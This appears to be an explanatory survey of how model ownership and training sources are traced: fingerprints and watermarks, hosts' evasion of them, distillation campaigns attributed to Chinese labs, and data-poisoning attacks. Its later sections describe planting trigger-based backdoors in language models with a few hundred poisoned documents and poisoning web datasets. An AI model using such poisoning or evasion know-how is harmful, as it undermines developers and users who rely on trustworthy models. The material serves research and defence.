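Similar training data is the main source of error in all tests based on resemblance. Kuditipudi and colleagues demonstrated this with Pythia-1.4B and a second model that EleutherAI trained separately on a deduplicated version of the Pile. The two models gave the same next token on 79.8% of prompts, while an actual fine-tune of Pythia-1.4B matched it on 77.1%. No control model exceeded 64.5%, so the agreement test would wrongly classify the two models as related, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. The prompts came from the Pile itself, which may have increased the agreement.

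The problem extends beyond models from one developer. Wu and colleagues compared Pythia with three other groups of models trained on the Pile, and with models that had no documented connection to it.

| Compared with Pythia | Main difference from Pythia | Corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Separate project by the same developer | 0.43 |
| RWKV-4-Pile | Different architecture | 0.43 |
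| Cerebras-GPT | Different developer and tokenizer | 0.35 |
| No documented relationship | – | 0.15 |

The resemblance also appears very early in training. Two Pythia models of different sizes already had a corrected overlap of 0.25 after 0.7% of their training. At that point, the correct answer was among the 20 most likely tokens for only 2% of factual prompts, so the models can't have resembled each other just because both had learned the right answers.

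Sending more prompts only measures the misleading resemblance more precisely. The ideal control would be a model trained from scratch on B's data, but such models rarely exist outside research families like Pythia. Stemma's focus on unusual mistakes should help, though models trained on the same text may also learn the same mistakes. Its hardest unrelated pairs came from separate groups of Qwen models with similar training recipes, and were probably an easier test than the Pythia twins.

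The order test avoids the problem because it counts twins trained on differently shuffled data as independent. A laboratory that kept its training order could screen many hosted models with Stemma, then run the more expensive order test on the few that match. A laboratory without that record would need other evidence, ideally the suspect model's weights, to rule out shared training data.

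## Planting identifying marks in a model

A developer can mark a model before release by training it to give an answer chosen at random and kept secret. Two models trained on the same text can make the same mistakes, but they won't both learn one developer's secret answer. The developer can therefore look for the mark in suspect models later, without needing control models or a record of the training order. Researchers call these marks watermarks, fingerprints or backdoors. Planted marks can't protect a model that its owner released without one.

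### Marks in the weights and marks in the answers

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid a string of bits in one layer of an image classifier. The owner generates a secret matrix of random numbers, X, with one row for each bit. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each of the layer's weights by the matching number in row j and adds up the products:

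bit j = 1 if Xⱼ₁w₁ + Xⱼ₂w₂ + … ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

During training, an extra penalty adjusts the weights until every sum that encodes a bit of the mark has the right sign. This hardly affected the classifier's error rate, which was 7.97% with a 256-bit mark and 8.04% without one. The mark survived fine-tuning and was still complete after the researchers pruned 65% of the parameters. However, an owner can read it only with access to the model's weights.

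Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, put the mark in the model's answers instead, so that the owner can check it through an API. They gave 100 abstract images secret random labels and trained a classifier on them along with its normal data, in much the same way that attackers plant backdoors. The marked classifiers gave the secret label for all 100 images. Unmarked ones did so for 7% of the images when there were 10 possible labels and 1% when there were 100, roughly what guessing would achieve.

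### Marks for language models

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) applies this idea to language models. The publisher fine-tunes a model to answer ten secret keys with the Japanese word for "hedgehog". Each key is a jumble of characters from sources such as classical Chinese and Japanese Pokémon names, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". To check a suspect model, the publisher sends it the keys and looks for the Japanese word. The method worked on 11 models, and the marks persisted through later fine-tuning.

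They were much less robust to a host's hidden instructions. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, found that an instruction to answer courteously cut the probability of the expected answer below 4%. Their own method, Chain & Hash, therefore trains the model to give its secret answers under many instructions.

Chain & Hash also prevents the owner from choosing the answers freely. The owner writes a list of ten questions and a list of 256 short replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". Software hashes each question together with both lists, and the last byte of the hash (a number from 0 to 255) selects the reply. Changing any question therefore reassigns the replies to all ten. To claim a model, the owner reveals both lists so anyone can work out the expected replies. The suspect model must give at least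 two of them.

Once an owner reveals a mark as evidence, it usually can't be used again, because hosts can block that query. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, therefore wanted to plant thousands of marks. Training a model to give random answers to natural questions damages it after a few hundred marks. Their method, Perinucleus, uses answers that are sensible but uncommon. The owner lists the unmarked model's possible next tokens from most to least likely, skips those that make up the first 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. The owner then trains the model to give that token, and later checks whether a suspect model gives it as its most likely answer.

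Researchers planted 24,576 marks in Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss of performance. In a version with 8,192 marks, more than 60% of them survived fine-tuning on a standard instruction dataset.

### How many matches are enough

Suppose an unrelated model gives the expected answer to each secret query with probability q, and its answers are independent. The chance of at least k matches in n queries is the sum, for every i from k to n, of:

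C(n, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i queries from n. Russinovich and colleagues use q = 0.001, because the unmarked models they tested gave the expected reply less often than that. For at least two matches in ten queries, it is easiest to subtract the chances of zero matches and one match from 1:

1 − 0.999¹⁰ − 10 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.000045

That is about 1 in 22,000. The table shows how the result changes with the number of matches required. The last column is for a heavily altered copy in which each mark has a 30% chance of surviving.

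| Matches required out of 10 | Chance that an unrelated model passes | Expected false matches among 2 million unrelated models | Chance of catching the altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 19,900 | 97% |
| 2 | 1 in 22,000 | 90 | 85% |
| 3 | 1 in 8.4 million | 0.24 | 62% |

Two matches are strong evidence against a single model the owner already suspected, but much weaker evidence if the owner found that model by searching an entire hub.

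Perinucleus needs more matches because its answers are plausible ones that an unrelated model might also give. However, the owner picks each answer at random from three candidates, so q can't exceed 1/3 for any model built without knowledge of the choice. Nasery and colleagues use this to limit the false positive rate when at least m of M answers match (and m is more than a third of M):

false positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/3)²)

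If 60 of 100 answers match, the rate is at most about 7 in 10 million.

The independence assumption fails when a single cause can produce several matches. In Instructional Fingerprinting, all ten keys have the same answer. An unrelated model whose training data happened to include published examples of the keys might answer "hedgehog" to all ten. In the extreme case, ten matches are no better evidence than one, and the chance of a false match is q, or 1 in 1,000. Perinucleus avoids this because the owner makes a separate random choice for each query. The calculation also fails if the claimant chose the queries after seeing the suspect model's answers.

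### A different mark for each customer

An owner who shares a model privately can plant a different mark in each copy, as Uchida and colleagues suggested in 2017. Suppose the laboratory gives B to three customers, and a hosted model later gives the secret answers planted in the second customer's copy. The hosted model must have come from that copy, but the customer may not have leaked it. Someone could have stolen the copy from the customer, or from the laboratory, which knows all the marks.

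Customers can try to escape detection by comparing their copies. If only one copy has learned the secret answer to a query, the copies will disagree on that query, and the customers can avoid answering it. Nasery and colleagues counter this by planting each mark in a random selection of copies. A group of colluding customers will then share some marks, which they can't find by comparing their copies.

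In one experiment with 2,048 copies, each mark had a 24.3% chance of going into any particular copy. With 2,048 marks, three colluders would have about 29 in common. The owner scores each copy by counting the detected marks it contains. If the colluders hide all their other marks, each of their copies still scores about 29, while a typical innocent copy scores about 7. With more than 2,048 marks in total, or about 500 per copy, the owner almost always identified at least one of the three.

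The number of marks needed for a guarantee grows slowly with the number of customers but very quickly with the number of colluders. Going from three colluders to four raises the number of marks needed about 25-fold. Nasery and colleagues expect large groups to be rare, because running several copies for every query is expensive. They didn't test colluders who also fine-tune the model.

### Hosts that try to hide the mark

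A mark that survives fine-tuning and quantisation may still fail against someone who wants to hide it. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten schemes against a host trying to hide the mark. The host has the weights, understands the scheme and controls what the API returns, but doesn't know the secret queries and has no other model of the same quality.

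The host defeated every secret query for eight schemes, including Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash and Perinucleus. It defeated 94% of queries for EditMF, which plants facts about fictitious novels, and 65% for a scheme that trains a statistical pattern into answers on one subject, like those developers use to mark generated text. The host's model usually lost no more than about 10% of its benchmark performance.

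These percentages refer to individual queries, and an owner may need only a few to succeed. If 6 of 100 independent marks still work and q is 0.001, the chance that an unrelated model would do as well is about 1 in a billion. The results also depend on how strictly the owner compares answers. When the owner accepted the expected reply anywhere in the text, about 5% of the Chain & Hash marks still worked, or about six of the 128 in that experiment. But looser matching also raises q, so the owner would have to measure q again.

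Even so, the study exposed several bad assumptions. Most schemes relied on the host passing on a memorised answer word for word. Their designers also assumed such answers wouldn't stand out, but the models often produced them with far higher confidence than ordinary answers. Some secret queries looked nothing like a real user's question. In other schemes, traces of the mark leaked into ordinary answers, where a host could study them.

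Nasery and colleagues point out that if an owner trains identifying marks less strongly to make them less conspicuous, ordinary fine-tuning is more likely to erase them. Their tests covered only schemes that an owner can check through an API, so they don't show how well marks in the weights would hold up.

### Newer designs

*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed list of answers with a secret code. A registration authority generates a key for the owner and uses it to build an encoder, which turns sentences into scrambled input. The owner trains the model to recover the original sentences, with added redundancy (an error-correcting code) so that damaged output can be repaired. In a dispute, a judge encodes a sentence, sends it to the suspect model and measures how closely the repaired output resembles the original.

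The judge can use a different sentence each time, so a host who learns one query and its answer can't use them to block the next. The check doesn't require an exact match, so it tolerates some rewriting. In tests on 12 models with more than ten kinds of attack, iSeal identified the marked model every time, while the success rate of earlier methods fell to 0% under some of the attacks.

This is a clear improvement, but Xiong and colleagues chose the attacks themselves, and researchers trying to break someone else's design might find stronger ones. Scrambled input also probably looks different from a normal question, so a host might learn to refuse it. Owners also have to trust the authority and the judge with their secrets.

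*CTCC* (2025) hides the trigger in a conversation. For example, a user says that they dislike drinking water, then later mentions drinking three bottles of it, and the contradiction prompts the secret answer. The owner can invent new contradictions after revealing old ones. When the researchers altered the wording of queries to Llama 2 and Mistral models, the earlier method Instructional Fingerprinting did better in three of four comparisons, so the claim that CTCC is consistently more robust than earlier methods is too strong. CTCC still depends on a fixed answer, which a host could block after seeing it once.

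*Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) addresses only part of this problem. Its queries mix languages and are meant to pass for natural text, but the owner still checks whether the output begins with an exact answer. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains a model to organise its answers on one subject in particular ways. The owner looks for these structures in answers to ordinary questions, and the design accounts for hosts who rewrite the output or distil the model. This approach seems more promising because the owner needs neither strange queries nor exact answers.

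### False claims of ownership

People can produce convincing marks for models they never made. With the method of Uchida and colleagues, for example, a false claimant could generate a random matrix, apply it to somebody else's published weights, and reverse the signs in every row that gives the wrong bit. The matrix would then extract the claimant's name from the weights. With black-box access, a claimant could collect odd answers that a model already gives and present them as planted marks.

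A dated commitment, like the published hash of a training order, prevents both tricks. Before releasing the model, the owner publishes a hash of the secret queries, their answers, the marked model and a random value that stops others from guessing the contents. Adi and colleagues suggest publishing the hash in a time-stamped public record such as a blockchain. The queries stay secret, and the commitment to any mark invented after seeing the model will have a later date.

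Chain & Hash needs this protection too. Russinovich and colleagues argue that forgery is infeasible because a claimant has at most a 1 in 256 chance of guessing each reply, but a claim needs only two matches in ten. At q = 0.001, someone who kept trying new sets of questions could expect one to pass by luck after about 22,000 attempts. A claimant could even publish thousands of commitments in advance and reveal only one that passed. A judge should therefore probably require more than two matches.

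Sometimes two claims are both true. If the medical firm plants its own mark in F, the hobbyist's merged model M might contain both the firm's mark and the laboratory's. Russinovich and colleagues settle such disputes by having each party check for its mark in the other's earliest public version. The laboratory can find its mark in F, but the firm can't find its mark in B, so B came first.

Dates don't help against a claimant who prepares a false mark in advance. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), Liu, Zhang and colleagues created images that cause many independently trained classifiers to make the same mistake. A claimant can commit to these images before a rival has trained a model, then cite that model's mistakes as proof of copying. The attack worked against every scheme they tested and on Amazon's Rekognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports the same weakness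 in three methods that test a model's existing behaviour.

In these cases the claimant has deliberately made q large, so the calculation above no longer applies. A judge can check for this by trying the queries on models known to be independent, which should fail them. It would be safer still if the claimant didn't choose the queries, which is why the registration authority supplies the sentences in iSeal.

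Comparing weights requires the same precaution. *SELF* (2025) describes a false-claim attack on the invariant-based method of Zeng and colleagues, which relies partly on the embeddings of selected tokens. Choosing those tokens carefully made Qwen1.5-7B look closely related to Llama2-7B without changing either model.

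## Detecting models trained on another model's outputs

Distillation is the hardest kind of copying to trace because the student's developer takes only the teacher's answers. The developer doesn't copy the teacher's model file, so there is no hash to match. Comparing weights can reveal any base model the student started from, but not the teacher. Most marks planted in the teacher also fail, because they appear only in answers to secret queries, which a distiller who doesn't know them is unlikely to send.

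Innocent explanations are also more plausible here than for copied weights. People post chatbot answers on websites and forums, and developers later train on those pages. A model could pick up B's phrasing, mistakes or even B's name from them, even if its developer never queried B.

The available evidence comes from the provider's records and from tests on the student model, and a convincing accusation needs both, along with something to connect them. The records show which accounts collected answers, how they paid and what they asked, but rarely what happened to the answers afterwards. Tests can show what the student learned from, though they seldom show how its developer got the material.

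### Traces of watermarked text

One method requires the provider to watermark its model's output by nudging the model towards words that a secret key selects. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) found that another model fine-tuned on such text picks up a slight preference for the same words.

The key and the preceding few tokens determine which possible next tokens are "green". The tester gives the suspect model some text and counts how often the token it predicts is green. If half of all tokens are green at each point, a model that never learned from the marked text should predict about 5,000 green tokens in 10,000 predictions, with a standard deviation of 50. If the suspect model predicts 5,200, the p-value is about 0.00003. The same 52% in only 1,000 predictions gives a p-value of about 0.10. The tester should count a repeated phrase only once, because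 the model will probably make the same prediction every time.

*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, reports p-values below 0.00001 when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. According to *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), the strength of the signal depends on factors including the watermark, the share of marked text in the training data, model size and the fine-tuning method.

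A developer who deliberately distils a model could easily take more than 5% of a fine-tuning set from its marked outputs. Stray chatbot answers would probably make up a much smaller share of a pretraining corpus with trillions of tokens, so they are less likely to trigger the test. A low p-value shows that marked text reached the training data, but not whether the developer queried the provider's model, bought the text or downloaded it from a public website.

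A provider could use a different watermark key for each account, so that a trace would point to the account that received the text. This would work less well against a distiller who spreads queries over thousands of accounts, because they would collect very little text under any one key.

### Tests without a watermark

Sander and colleagues found it difficult to detect training on unmarked text in the most realistic situations. More recent methods try to detect it with membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a particular example. This approach assumes that a model assigns higher probability to its training examples than to similar text it wasn't trained on.

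*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) extends membership inference from testing individual examples to testing whether a model was trained on another model's outputs. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) looks at how confident a student model is in its own answers. In a comparison of 20 questions from the distillation data with 20 others, the student produced many more tokens with a probability close to 1 on the questions it had trained on. This can help identify which questions were in the training set, but it is weaker evidence of which model was the teacher, because several models could have answered the same public questions.

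In a preliminary study, *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) test whether a suspect model learned from a particular teacher model. They train "shadow models" to imitate the suspect's two possible histories, some on the teacher's written reasoning and others only on reference answers. They then measure how well each model predicts the teacher's reasoning and compare the suspect's score with the shadow models' scores. For example, if the suspect scored higher than all 49 independent shadow models, the p-value would be 1/50, or 0.02.

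The test detected every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02 when Qwen2.5-7B was the teacher and the suspects started from Llama-3.2-3B. That level allows about 20 false matches for every 1,000 independent models, which is too many for screening a model hub. A bigger concern is that the independent shadow models never learned from any model's reasoning, whereas a real suspect may well have learned from a different teacher. A fairer test would include shadow models distilled from other teachers. Training realistic shadow models for a suspect with hundreds of billions of parameters would also be very expensive.

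General similarity tests are weaker still because, as in the Nemotron study, they can't separate distillation from shared training data.

### Identifying who sent the queries

The best-documented accusations rely on providers' records. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so it considered the accounts a breach of its regional rules as well as its terms of service.

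A single prompt from such a campaign can look harmless. Anthropic's example is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst. It becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Some of their prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for training a reasoning model.

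These patterns suggest that somebody was collecting training data. To find out who, Anthropic compared IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic reports that it traced metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

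The links to named staff would be strong evidence of who sent the prompts, but Anthropic didn't publish the metadata, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and used the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips. The switch to a new model is much weaker evidence, since any heavy user might want the latest version.

### Seven labs and 151 million exchanges

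In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) made further accusations against seven Chinese labs.

| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Main activity alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May–July | Made Claude write out its reasoning and saved it to train Qwen |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May–July | Forwarded customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges |
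| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Forwarded selected customers' requests and extracted Claude's reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Extracted Claude's reasoning and used Claude to clean it |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Bought transcripts from data vendors |
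| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Ran a reselling service through a shell company |

The Alibaba figure overlaps with an earlier one, so the two can't be added. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to actors linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much training data a lab obtained. Anthropic attributed to Zhipu more than 3 million exchanges that took place over ten days in June, but Zhipu used most of them to clean material it had already collected. Some of Moonshot's exchanges served its customers. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the 151 million exchanges include that work.

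Anthropic can observe the queries but not the training, which happens on someone else's computers. It says Alibaba used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't explain how it traced the transcripts to those three models. It may have seen more than the queries. SenseTime, for example, used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs, and that code would be much better evidence than a large number of prompts. Anthropic doesn't report testing any of the models it suspects were trained on Claude's outputs.

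Such a test might be feasible for any of these models whose weights are public. Anthropic could take answers that Alibaba's accounts received and similar answers that nobody received, then check whether Qwen assigns higher probability to the first group. An independent tester could repeat the comparison if Anthropic shared both groups.

Claude's hidden reasoning would be especially useful for detecting models trained on Claude's outputs. To discourage distillation, Anthropic's API returns a coded reference to Claude's raw reasoning instead of the text. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. That text is unlikely to appear on ordinary websites, so if a student model assigned it unusually high probability, accidental exposure through web data would be a poor explanation.

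Testing a model through its API can mislead if the provider relays requests to another model. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over one ten-day period, and customers received Claude's answers under the Kimi name. A tester among those customers could have concluded that Kimi closely resembled Claude, when both sets of answers came from Claude. A customer who used the answers to train another model would also have recorded Kimi as the teacher instead of Claude. Testers can avoid this problem by testing published weights.

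The case against MiniMax is more circumstantial. Anthropic reports that MiniMax's shell company resells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and hides its connection to MiniMax. Anthropic infers that the purpose is to collect exchanges for training. That is plausible, but MiniMax could also be running the service for profit.

### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

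The agencies list the American models that each company allegedly used. For DeepSeek and Moonshot they also list the skills taken, but give no account numbers, traffic records or test results. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' development. Heavy use suggests that the companies valued the American models' answers, but it can't show how good the companies' own models would have been without them.

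All the companies except StepFun also appear in Anthropic's September report. This may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and the agencies could have relied on the same records.

Some dates are also wrong. The agencies claim that DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Three of the 12 were released later: GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The original versions of V3 and R1 came out in December 2024 and January 2025, before any of the four Claude models on the list.

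The most charitable explanation is that the agencies meant later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek kept updating during 2025, but gave too early an end date. The mistake makes the advisory unreliable evidence of which model learned from which, though it doesn't show that DeepSeek did nothing wrong. The advisory's list for Moonshot has a different problem, which is that it groups GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence, with models that companies offer only under restrictive terms.

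The agencies also claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, had accused Moonshot in July of distilling US models. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who pointed out that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, which would have left 15 days to train a frontier model.

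The reply omits an earlier period of access. eWeek's account implies that Fable 5 was restricted on 12 June, and *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes the 30 June announcement as restoring customers' access. Moonshot could therefore have collected answers during that earlier period, more than a month before K3's launch. That is still very little time to train a frontier model from scratch, but it could be enough to add new examples during final fine-tuning.

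But Anthropic's September report doesn't corroborate the claim. It states that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and the only attempt to distill Fable it describes is Zhipu's. The agencies may have other evidence about Moonshot, but they don't present any with the claim.

The advisory recommends that US AI companies look for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, including new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. It also recommends that they "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training, and that they share information, because a campaign spread over several providers may look unremarkable to each one.

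Under the second recommendation, customers whom a company wrongly suspects may receive worse answers without knowing it. The agencies also report that distillers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Altered answers might be more useful as evidence if the provider records a distinctive change for each suspected account and later looks for it in new models.

### Replies from China and the defence of distillation

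The accused companies have mostly been silent. None of the three labs named in February had replied when TechInformed published its report. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment on the June accusation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). None of the six companies in the September advisory immediately responded to requests for comment (Deccan Chronicle, *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*).

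The Chinese government did reply to the advisory. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance and urged the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson calls distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatens countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese firms.

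Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that the Foreign Ministry didn't address the allegations against individual companies or the technical account of how they routed their requests. Its silence isn't an admission, particularly when a company might face sanctions or lawsuits. But the ministry also didn't challenge the agencies over the DeepSeek dates, which could easily have embarrassed them.

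The Commerce Ministry is right that American companies train on Chinese models' outputs, as NVIDIA does with Qwen's. Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, also described distillation as widely adopted when he commented on the June accusation reported by Chen and Zhang. Anthropic accused SenseTime itself three months later.

Many American companies share the concern about restricting distillation. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including NVIDIA, Amazon and, later, OpenAI, to a July letter led by Microsoft. Microsoft (2026) and the other signatories warn policymakers not to confuse legitimate techniques such as distillation with misappropriation. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, NVIDIA's published copy of the letter, favours targeted legal and commercial measures over sweeping restrictions.

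Anthropic also accepts that distillation is legitimate and uses "illicit" for large, covert campaigns without authorisation. The disagreement is therefore about permission and deception. The AI experts Shen cites rejected the charge of intellectual property theft, partly because a model's output isn't copyrighted. Even if they are right, using false identities or stolen payment cards could be unlawful for other reasons, but evidence that a student model learned from Claude would not prove that its developer did so.

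### Resellers and purchased transcripts

Distillers often reach a provider's models through a reseller. Chinese users buy access to American models through "transfer stations", which forward their requests and hide where they came from. ChinaTalk reports that they sell access to Anthropic's models for as little as 10% of the official price. Their customers include students, professors, software developers and hobbyists. Uren explains that resellers keep prices low partly by collecting free sign-up credits and selling logs of their customers' conversations to model makers.

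Heavy traffic through a network of fake accounts is not enough to identify a distiller, because it could come from thousands of people who want cheap access to Claude. In one case from February, one network managed more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Some of the accounts Alibaba used in 2026 also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic's count for each lab depends on separating this traffic correctly, and Anthropic hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to judge how well it did.

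Purchased transcripts are even harder to trace. Suppose a reseller opens 500 accounts with the laboratory that owns B and sells access to students. The reseller saves their conversations and sells them to a data vendor, which sells them to a company that uses them to train a new model, S. The laboratory's logs lead to the reseller, and the prompts are real students' questions. A test on S might show that it learned from B's answers, but not that the company bought them. The company never had an account with the laboratory and may not know that the transcripts came from a reseller that broke the laboratory's terms.

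The transcripts may also be labelled with the wrong model. Uren reports that some resellers charge for a frontier model but send the requests to a cheaper one. The company could then record B as a teacher in good faith when many of the answers came from another model. The vendor's sales records could show where the transcripts came from, but the laboratory has no access to them. Its best option is probably to mark its answers differently for each account in advance, so that a trace in S leads back at least as far as the reseller.

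## Tracing training data and detecting its unauthorised use

Datasets change as often as models do, so each version needs its own record. A full record lists the sources, their licences, the collection dates, any filters or other changes, and a hash of the resulting dataset. The table shows an invented example for the web pages that the laboratory collected to train B.

| Version | Made from | Process | Pages | Hash |
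|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 40,000 websites | Downloaded 3–20 March | 10,000,000 | 8b1f |
| D2 | D1 (8b1f) | Removed pages not in English | 6,200,000 | 27ce |
| D3 | D2 (27ce) | Removed duplicates | 4,900,000 | f40a |
| D4 | D3 (f40a) | Removed one website at its owner's request | 4,888,000 | 95d3 |

B's record should name the exact dataset version used to train it, because if that was D3, B learned from the website whose owner objected. The hash of a whole version can't show which pages changed, so the laboratory also needs a list of every page with its address, download date, licence and hash.

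Routine data cleaning can destroy some of this information. If an article appears both on its author's website and on a site that copied it, the laboratory might keep the copy when it removes duplicates and lose the author's licence terms. Software such as *DLProv* (2025) therefore aims to record the whole workflow, including data preparation.

### When the content behind an address changes

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, because storing the images would be expensive or raise privacy and copyright problems. Users download the images themselves, sometimes years after anyone reviewed them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker could exploit this delay by buying expired domain names and putting different images at the listed addresses.

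At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had already expired. To test the effect of so few images, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases. The researchers looked for real attacks of this kind and found none.

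A hash of each image prevents the substitution if the download software checks it. Six of the datasets added hashes after the researchers warned their maintainers. But strict checking also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Keeping a copy of the images avoids this loss, where cost and copyright allow it.

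Hashes don't help if the content was already bad when the maintainer recorded them. Developers usually train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, which copy the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can vandalise an article just before it is copied. Volunteers may undo the edit within minutes, but the snapshot keeps it, and the snapshot's hash will match for everyone who downloads it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, ignoring obstacles such as bans and limits on editing. They suggest delaying each snapshot to give moderators time to revert malicious edits. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share caught from 50% to 90%.

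### How few documents an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that poisoning a large model takes about as many documents as poisoning a small one. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and added documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

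The backdoor Souly and colleagues planted produced only gibberish, which is fairly harmless, and they didn't test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors did survive such training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but with a far larger share of the data poisoned (0.1%). It is still unclear whether a few hundred documents could plant a lasting and more dangerous backdoor in a commercial model.

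Reading samples of the data is unlikely to expose an attack this small. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. Someone who read 100,000 of them at random would have about a 9% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents. A lineage record won't reveal the first poisoned document either, but once someone has found it, the record shows which website it came from and when, which other documents came from the same site, and which models were trained on them.

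### Missing licences and Apache Sourcelume

Few models are published with the names of their training datasets, and some of those names are hard to trace. Jewitt and colleagues found 12,514 different dataset names in the metadata of the models they traced, but could match only 10,193 to a dataset on Hugging Face.

Licence information is also poor. According to Jewitt and colleagues, the Data Provenance Initiative, an earlier research project, found that many datasets had no explicit licence and that hosting sites had relabelled some with looser terms than their creators intended. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) cites a 2024 audit that found popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets. Jewitt and colleagues' later audit found that even among the permissively labelled datasets they checked, 96.5% lacked the full licence text. For comparison,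 they cite research that found incomplete licences in 7–15% of packages in three major software registries, though the studies used different measures.

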